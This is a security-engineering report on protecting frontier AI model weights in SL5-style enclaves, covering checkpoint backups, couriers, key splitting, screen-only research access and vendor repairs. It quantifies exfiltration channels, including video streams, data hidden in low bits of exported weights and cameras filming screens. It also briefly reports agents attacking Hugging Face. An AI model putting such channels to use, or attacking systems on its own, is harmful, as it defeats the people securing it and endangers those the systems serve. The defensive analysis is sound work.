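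A developer can't count on compression to get valuable synthetic data through a narrow link, so it doesn't rescue the SL5 premise for that data. Under Redwood's optimistic assumption of 0.1 bits per token, even the trillion-token training set would shrink to 12.5 GB and cross in about six weeks. But Redwood's scheme leaves out whatever the weak model could have predicted, so the number of bits that remain roughly measures how much the two models differ. A dataset that shrank this much would have little to teach a student as good as the weak model, and a more useful dataset would take more bits.

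A company that sells answers to the public faces the same risk without any break-in, because a rival can become a customer. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone, such as raising the cost of distillation or lowering the quality of the resulting model, are unlikely to remove the incentive, and suggests that governments might need broader policy tools. For an enclave, the risk depends on who receives the answers. If they all go to screened employees on an isolated network, a thief has to get them out of that network too, but a developer that sends them to millions of customers has to assume that someone will train on them.

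### Training the smaller model inside

A developer who wants to distill its own model can keep the bulk data inside the enclave by training the student there. The teacher writes the 4 TB of text, or all 300 TB of probabilities, to storage in the enclave for the student to read, and only progress reports and scores still flow out. This works very well if the student will also run inside. However, the training takes up protected accelerators, and staff have to get the training code tested and signed.

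The same solution covers synthetic data for the developer's next large model, as long as that model trains in the same enclave. If it trains in another enclave, the data has to travel on encrypted disks, because the SL5 draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves.

Developers often train a student model to run elsewhere, such as on cheaper machines that serve the public. A student with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 GB, less than a fiftieth of the size of the text it trained on. Sending it out at 25 kilobits per second would take more than eight months (arithmetic). The developer would probably carry it out on a disk instead, which raises the same questions as moving any finished weights.

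Exporting the student also gives a thief less than exporting the dataset would. The student is one model with limited abilities, while the dataset can be used to train many models, including larger ones. The developer should still test the student before release, because a student nearly as capable as the teacher may need its own enclave.

Reviewers also need to confirm that the file contains the student, because an intruder could replace the student's weights with part of the teacher's. Seventy gigabytes is 35 percent of the compact copy of the illustrative model, more than the 25 percent that RAND warned might be dangerous. Reviewers could catch a crude substitution by loading the file on a separate machine inside and checking that it runs and performs like the student. A careful intruder might hide stolen data in the last few bits of each weight, where it would barely affect performance.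 Rounding the weights on that separate machine before export would destroy most of the hidden data but reduce the student's quality somewhat.

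## How can checkpoints reach a backup or serving site?

Every useful checkpoint contains the model's weights, so sending one to another site means the weights must leave the enclave. The frequent checkpoints that protect a training run from hardware faults can stay inside. Only the occasional copy that protects against losing the building has to leave, and it can travel on encrypted drives.

### What a checkpoint contains

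A checkpoint for resuming training is several times larger than the finished model. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common setup in which the checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter. The last column applies this figure to the illustrative model.

| Part | Bytes per parameter | Illustrative model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in the computation | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master weights | 4 | 4 TB |
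| Running average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

A gradient is a number that shows which way to adjust a weight. The optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights, uses the two running averages to set the size of each adjustment. Many adjustments are so small that rounding to two bytes would erase them, so the program also keeps a more precise master copy of the weights.

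At 10 gigabits per second, 14 TB takes 3.1 hours to send (arithmetic). Some developers save slightly less data per parameter. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes checkpoints that leave out the two-byte weights, which the program can recreate by rounding the master copy. These checkpoints take 12 bytes per parameter, or 2.0 TB for a model with 166.7 billion parameters.

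A backup without the weights would be safe to export but useless. Leaving out the optimizer's averages would shrink the backup from 14 TB to 6 TB, but *DataStates-LLM* (2026) warns that training can't restart successfully without them.

### Frequent checkpoints can stay inside

Developers save checkpoints often because large clusters fail often. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a typical interval of 30 minutes, and *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) gives 48 minutes for a trillion-parameter model. On Lablup's much smaller cluster, the training program saved about 1.3 TB every 2.2 hours during the main training phase.

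A standard formula gives the interval that wastes the least time:

T = √(2 × δ × M)

T is the time between checkpoints, δ is the time a save takes, and M is the average time between failures. With Lablup's figures of 18 seconds per save and 56.2 hours between failures, the formula gives an interval of 45 minutes. The actual interval was three times as long, and 23 failures destroyed an average of about an hour of work each. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 accelerators, which would shorten the interval to 3.3 minutes for the same save time.

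None of these checkpoints has to leave the building. Han and colleagues keep copies in three places, each for a different kind of failure. If a program crashes, it reloads from its own server's memory. If the server fails, its replacement reloads from a neighboring server. If a whole rack loses power, the job reloads from a separate storage system. They call that storage remote, but it only has to survive whatever disabled the rack, so an enclave can keep it in a nearby room. They tested the design on only 16 accelerators, so their recovery times may not hold for a large cluster.

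Reloading from memory is also much faster than fetching a copy from another site. *Leto* describes a test of an existing method in which recovery took 88 seconds, including 53 seconds spent repeating lost work.

The main drawback of keeping everything inside is the disk space it takes. Storage use on Lablup's cluster grew by about 510 TB in 55 days, mostly from checkpoints. The illustrative model, saved every 48 minutes, would produce 2,700 checkpoints in a 90-day run, or 38 petabytes (arithmetic), so the operator would have to delete most of them. Some developers write checkpoints to object storage, as *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes. Companies often rent such storage from a cloud provider, but an enclave would need its own.

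### Losing the building

Companies sometimes lose a data center. During the 2026 war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS estimated early on that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). More than six months later, a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers lost data permanently.

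These were ordinary cloud facilities, but Hindustan Times notes that AI data centers tend to be far larger and so easier to hit. A fire or flood could have the same effect anywhere.

The SL5 draft (Thiergart et al., version 0.1) gives little guidance on this. It lists availability among its security objectives, alongside confidentiality and integrity, but has no section on contingency planning, the NIST control family that covers backups.

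### Why no schedule makes a network copy safe

Off-site backup over a network is a bulk outbound flow, because each checkpoint is larger than the weights. Sending checkpoints less often gives only limited protection. A 14 TB checkpoint is seven times the size of the 2 TB of weights, so a link just fast enough for one checkpoint a week could carry the weights out in a day. Even a link that needed a year for each checkpoint could carry out the weights in 52 days, or the 200 GB compact copy in about five. RAND's example cap of 5 percent of the weights a year would be safe enough, but one checkpoint would take 140 years to send. All these times are calculated from the file sizes and link speeds.

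Sending only the changes doesn't solve the problem either. Han and colleagues use these differential checkpoints for fast recovery, but they work only together with a full copy. Nearly every weight changes over a day of training, so a daily update at one byte per parameter would still be 1 TB, half the size of the weights.

The operator therefore has to accept a bulk transfer, find another route, or do without an off-site copy. The table compares five choices for the illustrative model, assuming a 90-day run, links of 10 gigabits per second, a six-hour drive between sites and a replacement cluster that is ready to use. The figures are calculated from these assumptions rather than measured.

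| Backup | Work lost with the building | Time to deliver the checkpoint | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault in the same facility | Up to 90 days, if the vault is destroyed too | 3.1 hours, if it survives | Another copy to steal, inside the same boundary |
| Diode to a distant vault | Up to 6.2 hours | 3.1 hours | A fast route for the weights as far as the vault |
| Encrypted drives, sent weekly | About 7 days | 8 hours | Nothing from a drive without its key |
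| Weekly drives, in shares | About 7 days | 8 hours or more | Nothing from any one share |
| Data and code only | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days of retraining | No weights, but the means to train a similar model |

Few companies will have a second large cluster standing idle, because each gigawatt of AI computing costs at least $50 billion, according to an estimate cited by Hindustan Times. If rebuilding takes six months, it makes no practical difference whether the checkpoint arrives in three hours or eight.

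### A vault at the end of a diode

A vault in the same facility is the easiest option, since the checkpoint never crosses the boundary. It protects against a storage failure or a fire in one hall. If possible, the vault should be in a separate building on the site, because at the AWS facilities the water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

A distant vault behind a diode protects against much more. The cluster sends each checkpoint through the diode with repair packets, and the vault checks the hash and stores the checkpoint. The vault has no other connection in normal use. After a disaster, two authorized people open its outward side and send the checkpoint to a new cluster.

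In this arrangement, the diode protects the backup from the cluster. An intruder who controls the training machines can't log in to the vault to delete or alter old copies. They can still send it junk, up to 108 TB a day at this speed, so the vault shouldn't discard its oldest files when it fills up. It could instead keep one copy from each week, regardless of what arrives later.

The diode doesn't protect the weights, which now exist in two places. Encrypting them before transfer helps if the vault never has the decryption key, but an intruder in the cluster could make it send the weights unencrypted, and an accomplice could then collect them from the vault. To prevent this, the vault can encrypt everything again on arrival, using a public key whose matching private key is stored elsewhere.

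The SL5 draft bans direct connections between enclaves, so a company following it probably couldn't use a distant vault like this. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a hostile state. A backup this large would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

### A courier with a 30 TB drive

Suppose a drive holds 30 TB and reads and writes at 2 GB per second, which large solid-state drives can do.

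1. Staff copy the 14 TB checkpoint onto the drive, which takes 1.9 hours.
2. Guards drive it to the other site in six hours.
3. Staff there copy it off, which takes another 1.9 hours.

The whole transfer takes 9.9 hours, an effective rate of 3.1 gigabits per second. With 20 full drives copied in parallel, the same trip would average 93 gigabits per second (arithmetic). A hardware cap on a network link can't limit this channel, so the operator has to count drives and search people.

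For a backup, the second copying step can wait until a disaster. If one drive leaves each week, the company loses at most about a week of training, or 8 percent of the run. It should send two identical drives in case one fails. Weekly trips would not suit clusters that train one model together, because they usually exchange data far more often.

Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" on such transfers but don't specify them. Guards, tamper-evident seals and a log of serial numbers seem like the minimum. Their draft does require two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them with the highest clearance.

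RAND's limit of 50 GB a month, which covers data carried on disks, was much stricter. A single 14 TB backup would use up 23 years of that allowance. The two positions are compatible only if a trip between two equally protected sites doesn't count as leaving.

A thief needs the key to read an encrypted drive, so the backup's security depends on who controls the encryption. A separate device at the exit should encrypt the drive, because an intruder on the training cluster could otherwise encrypt it with his own key and have it stolen in transit. The key also has to survive a disaster at the site. The draft calls for accelerators that hold keys in hardware the host computer can't read. This helps keep the keys secret, but a key stored only there will be lost if the building is destroyed.

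### Splitting the checkpoint or its key

The operator can split a backup so that no single piece reveals anything. The simplest method creates a 14 TB file of random bits, then flips each bit of the checkpoint where the random file has a 1. The result also looks random, and anyone with both files can reverse the process to recover the checkpoint. But losing either file destroys the backup, and each is as large as the original.

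It is much more efficient to encrypt the checkpoint once and split the 32-byte key. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method, can split the key into three shares, any two of which are enough to recover it. Suppose the key is 7. The operator picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The shares are the points on the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, with values 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them determine the line and give the key at x = 0. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one share isn't enough. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, which ensures that someone with only one share learns nothing about the key.

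If the company keeps the key shares in three cities, it can lose any one share and still restore the backup, while a thief has to steal two. Restoring takes longer, perhaps by a day if someone has to fly, because the people holding two of the shares have to meet. Combining the shares puts the whole key in one place again, so it should happen only inside the new enclave.

In one respect, splitting the key is less secure than splitting the checkpoint. A thief who has already copied the encrypted file needs only 64 bytes of key shares to decrypt it, and nobody would notice a theft that small on any link.

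### Keeping only what went in

Retraining is the only option that needs no bulk outbound flow. The data and code entered through the inward diode, so the operator can keep a copy outside, ideally far away. The operator also needs a record of the settings engineers changed during the run. That record might be a few megabytes, which would take under an hour to send out over a link at RAND's example cap.

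The copy won't include synthetic data that a model wrote inside the enclave, so the developer would have to generate it again. Retraining would also produce a similar model rather than the same one, so the developer would have to repeat its safety tests.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the odds of losing the building. Suppose those odds are 1 in 1,000 per year and a run costs $200 million, close to the figure RAND cites for Google's Gemini Ultra. A 90-day run then has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being cut short, on average halfway through, so the expected loss is about $25,000. That would barely cover the cost of guards, and it may be less than the expected loss from the added risk of theft. This estimate excludes the cost of falling months behind competitors, and the odds are much worse in a war zone.

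An off-site copy is much easier to justify after training. Losing the model would then waste the full cost of the run, and that risk lasts as long as the model is in use, but carrying one drive off-site once is enough to protect against it.

An attacker who steals the data and code doesn't get the weights, but could train a comparable model with a large cluster. Thiergart and colleagues count such research and software among the assets that need protection, so the outside copy also has to be well guarded.

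### Reading the backup back

Restoring a backup means sending data out of a vault that was built only to receive it. The new cluster also has to load a checkpoint saved for a different set of machines. The only way to confirm that a backup works is to load it and resume training from it.

A matching hash shows only that the vault received what the cluster sent. Each accelerator saves its own shard of the checkpoint, so one missing shard among thousands can prevent an exact restart. The checkpoint may also have been bad when the cluster saved it, for example because of silent data corruption. That is a reason to keep several generations of checkpoints.

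Lablup measured a median of 31 minutes to load a checkpoint and the training data during a routine restart, in a healthy building with fast storage. The storage averaged only about a fifth of its rated speed, so the times in the table above are optimistic.

Testing a checkpoint properly means loading it, training for a few steps and comparing the results with those recorded on the original cluster. Holding 14 TB takes at least 73 accelerators like those in Lablup's cluster, which have 192 GB of memory each. If the vault has its own accelerators, an intruder there could run the model as well as steal it. It is probably safer to carry a drive from the vault to an existing enclave once or twice a year and run the test there. Each trip also tests whether the shareholders can still produce the key.

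### Sending finished weights to serving sites

Serving a finished model requires neither the master weights nor the optimizer's averages, so the transfer for the illustrative model is 2 TB and takes 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A serving site can receive the model through an inbound diode like any other large file, but that diode protects only the serving site, because the weights have still left the training site, either over a link or on a drive.

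A serving site is also a greater risk than a vault. A vault can hold an encrypted file or a single share, but running a model requires full access to its weights, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains. Every serving site must therefore be able to decrypt the weights, and a thief can target whichever site is least secure.

The company could avoid the transfer by serving the model from the enclave where it was trained, but that would occupy accelerators it might prefer to use for training. Otherwise, drives work well, because a developer releases a major model only a few times a year and a day's delay matters little. Staff can encrypt each site's drive with a different key, so that a key stolen from one site won't open another site's drive. This approach would suit the data centers that RAND proposes for running finished models, because they would rarely need new weights.

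The sender also needs to know that the right machines will decrypt the drive. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to support remote attestation, using an identity key from the factory. The attestation request and answer are small enough for the courier to carry the request in and the answer back before the sender releases the decryption key.

Minor updates may not need a courier. A developer can often adjust a model by training a small add-on and leaving the main weights unchanged. An add-on of 1 billion parameters at 2 bytes each is 2 GB, so sending it would use all of RAND's example cap for about a week (arithmetic). A thief who intercepted the add-on would have little use for it without the main weights.

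Once a model is running at several sites, each site's copy of the weights is also a backup. The developer could then do without a separate vault for that model, but would need to keep a full checkpoint somewhere to continue the original training run.

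## Can researchers work through screens alone?

Researchers can do most of their daily work through screens alone, but this protects the weights only if the screens are in a guarded area or show very little. With screen-only access, keystrokes go into the enclave and pictures come out, while the files stay inside. Guards can watch over a drive that leaves once a week, but nobody can review each picture before it leaves, because a researcher's screen can change many times a second.

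### How a screen-only session works

A thin client is a terminal that does little except display pictures and pass on what the user types. The editor and other programs run on a machine inside the boundary.

1. The terminal sends each keystroke and mouse movement inward.
2. The machine inside passes them to the program, which redraws its window.
3. An encoder compares the new picture with the previous one, compresses the differences and sends them out.
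4. The terminal decodes the result and displays it.

Ordinary remote-desktop software can also share clipboards, printers and disks, any of which would let files out. An operator can block these channels in hardware by building the session from two one-way links, one carrying only keystrokes in and the other carrying only video out.

The session is still a two-way exchange, because the person at the desk reads the screen and types a response. A program that took over the terminal could do the same much faster, reading data encoded in the picture and typing requests for any lost pieces. This would give a thief the return path that a single diode blocks.

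Delay limits the checks an operator can add. If the terminal is 4,000 kilometers away, the round trip through fiber takes about 40 milliseconds, a delay most people can get used to. A human reviewer would add at least several seconds to every keystroke, which would make typing impractical. Only automatic filters are fast enough, and they can't reliably recognize stolen data hidden in a picture.

### How quickly a screen could carry out the weights

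Assuming a compressed video stream runs at 5 megabits per second, one stream could carry the illustrative 2 TB model in 37 days, and a thousand could carry it in 53 minutes. The table compares video with more restricted displays, using calculated rather than measured times.

| What leaves | Rate per person | One person, 2 TB | 1,000 people, 2 TB | 1,000 people, 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed video | 5 Mbit/s | 37 days | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |
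| One 200 kB still picture every 10 seconds | 160 kbit/s | 3 years | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| Plain text, 24 lines of 80 characters, redrawn every second | 15 kbit/s | 33 years | 12 days | 29 hours |
| Plain text at reading speed, 25 characters a second | 200 bit/s | 2,500 years | 2.5 years | 3 months |

Showing researchers only text greatly reduces the data crossing the link, provided the text is sent as characters rather than images. But a large staff cancels much of the gain. Even at reading speed, 1,000 people together receive 200 kilobits per second, eight times RAND's example limit of 5 percent of the weights a year.

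These times assume that an intruder controls the encoder and can put the weights straight into the stream. If the encoder is a separate device that the intruder can't alter, he has to draw the data on the screen, and compression will blur some of it. That slows the theft, but maybe only by a modest factor, because he can choose patterns that survive compression.

A cap on total video bandwidth low enough to work would rule out video. The ten-year cap of 51 kilobits per second is about 1 percent of one video stream's bandwidth. RAND's 5 percent rule, treated as a yearly allowance of 100 GB, would allow 44 hours of video a year for the whole company. Divided among 1,000 researchers over 250 working days, that allowance comes to 400 kB per person per day, or about 200 screens of plain text. This would be enough for someone who reads short reports but not for someone who scrolls through logs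 all day.

### What a guarded room changes

If researchers view the screens in a guarded room inside the enclave's own building, the video never crosses the network boundary. A thief would then have to capture the data from the screen, and copying the 200 GB compact copy by hand at one byte per second would take more than 6,000 years (arithmetic).

A camera is much faster. Suppose a program divides the screen into 129,600 black or white squares and changes them ten times a second. A camera that recorded every square would collect 1.3 megabits per second. At that rate, two weeks of continuous filming would capture the compact copy. A colleague would probably notice a screen full of flickering noise, but keeping cameras out is safer.

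Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose such rooms for outside auditors, who would hand over their phones at the door and then work freely with the model. One case that prompted the proposal was the January 2024 leak of a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, reportedly through an employee of a company Mistral had shared it with. Giving auditors only the model's answers would prevent such leaks, but the three researchers consider that access too shallow for a good audit.

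Volkov and colleagues also suggest a less strict measure, in which researchers use a locked-down laptop with no USB or video ports that serves only as a terminal. They describe the screen and keyboard as "human-bandwidth" access, which is true for the person using them. But the network link behind the laptop still carries megabits per second, and an attacker who breaks into the laptop's software can use that full rate. Volkov and colleagues would watch for unusual activity and lock suspicious terminals remotely, which might catch a theft that takes 37 days but could easily miss one spread across a thousand terminals.

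### What companies and laboratories do now

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 5, 2024) describes a more conventional system. Researchers connect through a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel over ordinary networks. Outgoing traffic can reach only destinations on an approved list. Several people must approve access to storage that holds sensitive weights, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. The paper doesn't mention screen-only sessions. An approved list limits where data can go but not how much, so it gives little protection if an attacker controls one of the destinations.

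Some supercomputer centers restrict file access more than login sessions. LLNL, the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, told users that desktop computers would no longer be able to mount its supercomputers' file systems (open them as if they were local disks), though users could still log in.

Secure environments for medical records and official statistics are closer to the screen-only model. In a typical one, researchers analyze the records on a remote desktop and cannot download anything. To take away a table or chart, they submit it to staff, who check, for example, that no cell describes so few patients that a reader could identify one.

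That export check suits an honest researcher who might reveal something by accident. It doesn't cover the video stream, which the researcher could photograph at home. A reviewer who can see that a table cell contains two patients still couldn't spot model weights hidden in the last digits of plotted values, and the same is true of telemetry.

Another approach is to send the researcher's program to the data. SafeInsights, a US education research project, asks organizations that build an enclave to decide which data it will hold and how a researcher's analysis code will reach it. The researcher doesn't need a live view of the records, so there is no video stream to protect.

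### Offices inside the SL5 boundary

The SL5 draft combines guarded rooms with a narrow link. Thiergart and colleagues allow remote offices, such as in San Francisco, if each is a Red Zone, a hardened area built to US government standards for handling intelligence. Red Zones have radio shielding and normally no windows. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are forbidden, so a researcher can't work from home or join a video call from the desk. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

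From such an office, a researcher can use a full remote desktop on machines in the wider SL5 Network without using any of the Weight Enclave's outbound cap. Any cap tight enough to protect the illustrative model would probably rule out a desktop running inside the enclave, because one 5 megabit-per-second stream sends out up to 54 GB a day.

The draft gives researchers little reason to want screen-only access to Weight Enclaves, because it prohibits interactive coding environments inside them. An interactive environment, such as a notebook, runs each new line as soon as the user enters it. That suits exploratory work, but it also lets an intruder run a line that reads the weights and disguises them as results. The draft also requires enclave code to be tested and signed before it runs, which rules out writing it on the spot.

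Researchers can still improvise in the wider network, because it may run code that hasn't been through full human review. They could develop a method there on a smaller, lower-risk model and then submit the finished program to the enclave.

### Algorithms fit on one screen

A new training method, like the secrets in an evaluator's report, is too small for an outbound cap to stop. It might take 300 lines of code, or about 12 kB. A good engineer could also grasp the main idea from a few screens and write it out again at home.

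*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, written for RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines this problem. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. To show their value, it reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. A thief with enough computing, data and skilled staff can apply a stolen method to every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

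The most valuable insights can be easy to steal. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most current language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call. Looking at someone's screen is also effective. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 Ponemon Institute experiment in which hired hackers tried to capture sensitive information by sight at 46 companies. The hackers succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes.

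RAND's five security levels for insights restrict screens more at each step. The third adds controls on clipboards and screen capture, and protection against people looking in through windows. The fourth adds privacy filters and permits remote work only from approved fixed locations. The fifth permits no remote work on the protected insights.

The main defense at the higher levels is compartmentalization, where people see only the part of the work they need. OpenAI has a version called "information tenting", which limits who has access to sensitive work and where employees may discuss it, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Futurism. In a screen-only system, a terminal should therefore open one project rather than the whole code base, though this can't stop researchers from remembering their own projects.

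A company may reasonably decide to protect its weights much more strictly than its methods. Thiergart and colleagues allow for this, since the construction rules for a facility depend partly on whether the company wants to prevent the theft of algorithms as well as weights.

### One working day under three sets of rules

The table describes how a researcher outside the enclave would work. Under "screens only", the researcher uses a full remote desktop running inside the enclave, which the SL5 draft would not allow. Under "signed batches", the researcher submits a finished program and receives a short report through a capped link. Under "no outward link", the researcher can send programs in but receives nothing back.

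| Task | Screens only | Signed batches | No outward link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | Works, with a slight lag | Works on a machine outside | Works on a machine outside |
| Launching a run | Works | Works after testing and signing | Works, but the researcher can't see whether it started |
| Debugging a crash | Works | Slow, with one report per attempt | Staff inside must do it |
| Inspecting activations | Works | Only with analysis planned in advance | Staff inside must do it |
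| Sharing a plot | On screen; a file needs an export check | Works if the plot is small | Someone must carry it out after review |

Researchers can still edit code and launch jobs in almost every setup, because these tasks mainly need data to go in. Sending data in batches slows debugging the most. A bug that takes ten attempts to fix, at one minute each on a live screen, takes ten minutes. If testing and signing add two hours to each attempt, it takes about 20 hours, or two and a half working days.

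Error reports are rarely a problem, since a 5 kB list of the functions that were running would take less than two seconds to send at 25 kilobits per second. A full copy of an accelerator's memory is much more useful for some bugs, but at 192 GB it is nearly the size of the compact model and may contain weights. It therefore has to stay inside, and anyone who needs to read it has to do so there. Researchers can avoid many crashes by first testing on a small model outside, though these tests will miss bugs that appear only at full scale.

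Researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, to learn how it reaches its answers. This work is well suited to screens, because a researcher can look at one chart while gigabytes of activations stay in place. But researchers usually decide what to examine next after seeing each chart, so the work is poorly suited to batches. The SL5 ban on interactive coding therefore affects these researchers more than most.

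A signed tool with adjustable settings would restore part of what researchers lose. The researcher would choose a layer, a passage of text and a type of chart, and the tool would return the result without running any new code. The draft allows requests to approved programs in the enclave, so this seems compatible with its rules. But the settings have to stay fairly limited, because a tool that accepts arbitrary formulas is effectively a coding environment.

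Sending a plot's data points is much faster than sending its image. A chart of 1,000 points might be a 200 kB image, which takes about a minute to send at 25 kilobits per second. The points take up 8 kB and can be sent in under three seconds, and a program outside can redraw the chart. Numbers are also easier to round and inspect than pixels.

If the cluster has no outward link, researchers have to go inside the facility to see results on a screen. A researcher who sees that the loss rose after step 40,000 can then leave and correct the code at his desk. Information still leaves the cluster this way, but only a few sentences a day.

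### Whether the lost productivity is worth it

Nobody seems to have measured how much working through screens slows AI research. Volkov and colleagues ask whether a secure room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 percent, by half or by a factor of ten, and leave the answer to future work. A working draft from NIST on securing supercomputers gives only the rule of thumb that ease of use and productivity trade off directly with security.

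The best recent evidence concerns isolation in general. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened the separation between its research machines and the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving figures. Staff had to examine each type of work separately before it could resume, and a significant number of these types were still on hold in mid-August. Much of the disruption came from changing a running system in a hurry. A company that designed its research around isolation from the start would probably face less disruption, though its researchers would still face the daily friction of working in isolation.

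The specialists RAND consulted about algorithmic insights generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed over whether strict measures were worth it because they valued the protected knowledge differently.

Whether working through screens alone is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it slows research. Suppose a theft would give a rival six months of progress. A 10 percent slowdown loses 1.2 months of progress a year, so screen-only work is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. A 50 percent slowdown loses six months a year, as much as a theft that was sure to happen. This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with a dangerous model, which may be the strongest reason to accept a slowdown. It also leaves out that a slowdown helps every competitor, while a theft may help only one.

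Working through screens may also hinder researchers less as models take over more of the coding. A model that works inside the boundary doesn't need a screen, and its supervisor may only need to read summaries and approve plans, which fits within a few hundred kilobytes a day. For work that people still do by hand, a company could test how much screens reduce output by moving one team to thin clients for a month and comparing it with a similar team, before paying for a shielded building.

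## Can vendors and incident responders manage without remote access?

Vendors and incident responders can manage without remote access if the site has enough spare parts and skilled staff. Researchers can plan around a slow link, but pump failures and intrusions happen without warning, so the operator has to hire the staff and stock the parts in advance.

### What ordinary support sends across the boundary

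When an accelerator, switch, storage system or cooling unit fails, it often reports the fault to its manufacturer automatically. The manufacturer's engineers then ask for a log bundle, a compressed file of recent records and settings. If they can't explain the fault from the bundle, they log in remotely and run tests. They then send a firmware fix, or ship a replacement and ask for the failed part back.

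The sizes in the table are illustrative, and the times are calculated for a link capped at 25 kilobits per second, RAND's example limit for the 2 TB model.

| Support flow | Direction | Size | Time to leave | Without remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware fix or advice | In | Any | None | Enters by diode after screening |
| Automatic fault report | Out | 2 kB | 0.6 seconds | Leaves in a fixed format |
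| Reviewed log extract | Out | 1 MB | 5 minutes | Leaves after review |
| Full log bundle | Out | 500 MB | 44 hours | Stays inside |
| Copy of one accelerator's memory | Out | 192 GB | 23 months | Stays inside, since it may hold weights |
| Remote session | Both | 5 Mbit/s of video | Exceeds the cap | An engineer works on site |
| Returned part | Out, by truck | Up to 30 TB | Depends on the truck | Staff destroy it |

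Only the remote session needs live two-way communication, because the engineer chooses each test after seeing the result of the last one. Staff can approximate it more slowly by running a test, sending out a few lines of the result and waiting for advice.

Log extracts need careful review because logs can contain account names, network maps and occasionally passwords. Some manufacturers encrypt parts of a bundle so that only they can read them, and a reviewer can't safely approve those parts. The buyer has to settle this before signing the purchase contract. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* gives similar advice about operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. It tells buyers to check whether their contracts let them require support for updates, monitoring and forensic investigation.

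### Parts that may still hold weights

Drives are the most dangerous parts to return. A 30 TB drive can hold 15 copies of the illustrative model, and a laboratory may be able to read the memory chips of a drive that is too broken to accept an erase command. If the operator encrypts every drive from first use and keeps the keys elsewhere, destroying a key makes that drive's data unreadable. But an intruder could have turned the encryption off, so also shredding the drive is safer. Some server makers sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives.

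Accelerator memory normally loses its contents within seconds or minutes of losing power, though chilling the chips can preserve the data for longer. Staff should therefore keep a failed accelerator unplugged for a day before removing it from the room. They also shouldn't let a visiting engineer test it before they cut the power. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next user of shared hardware can sometimes read data that the previous task left in accelerator memory, and a visiting engineer could do the same.

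Staff may overlook switches, many of which contain a small drive for their own software. The drive holds perhaps 100 GB, half the size of the compact copy. Pumps and power supplies usually have very little storage, but their control units are still worth checking.

The SL5 draft has no section on maintenance or the disposal of storage media. Thiergart and colleagues do require accelerators that detect tampering, and they suggest that a chip might respond by erasing its sensitive data. Their guidance on tamper protection over a chip's life mentions design, manufacturing and integration, but not maintenance and disposal, which the NIST text they build on also lists.

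Destroying every failed part is expensive but affordable. At the failure rate of Meta's later training job, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 29 interruptions a day. If one in five requires a new part, the site would replace about six parts a day, or 2,100 a year. Even if every part were an accelerator, at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the annual cost would be $63 million, about 2 percent of the purchase price of all the cluster's accelerators.

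The manufacturer would also lose the chance to examine failed chips. It could instead install test instruments at the site and leave them there permanently.

### Who does the repairs

The simplest replacement for a remote session is a vendor engineer who works at the site full time. Under the SL5 draft, someone with the highest clearance must constantly escort any vendor who lacks it, and the company must log everything the vendor does. The draft's two-person rule also applies throughout the visit. If each of the 2,100 repairs takes two hours and occupies two cleared employees, escorting takes 8,400 hours a year, the work of nearly five people.

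A company could avoid this by giving resident engineers full clearance, but it would then have more people to trust. Sella Nevo, a lead researcher on RAND's weights report, calculated in an interview that if 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98 percent chance of not stealing them, the chance that none does is about 37 percent (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Ten more people with the same access would raise the chance of a theft from about 64 to 70 percent (calculated here, assuming independent decisions). However, an engineer who replaces circuit boards doesn't need to read the weights, so clearance to enter the room shouldn't include a login.

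An escort who doesn't understand the work provides little protection. In 2025, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department computer systems. US citizens with security clearances, called "digital escorts", supervised the engineers but often lacked the technical expertise to do it properly. ProPublica also found that Microsoft's security plan mentioned escorted access for unscreened staff but not that some of them were foreigners based abroad.

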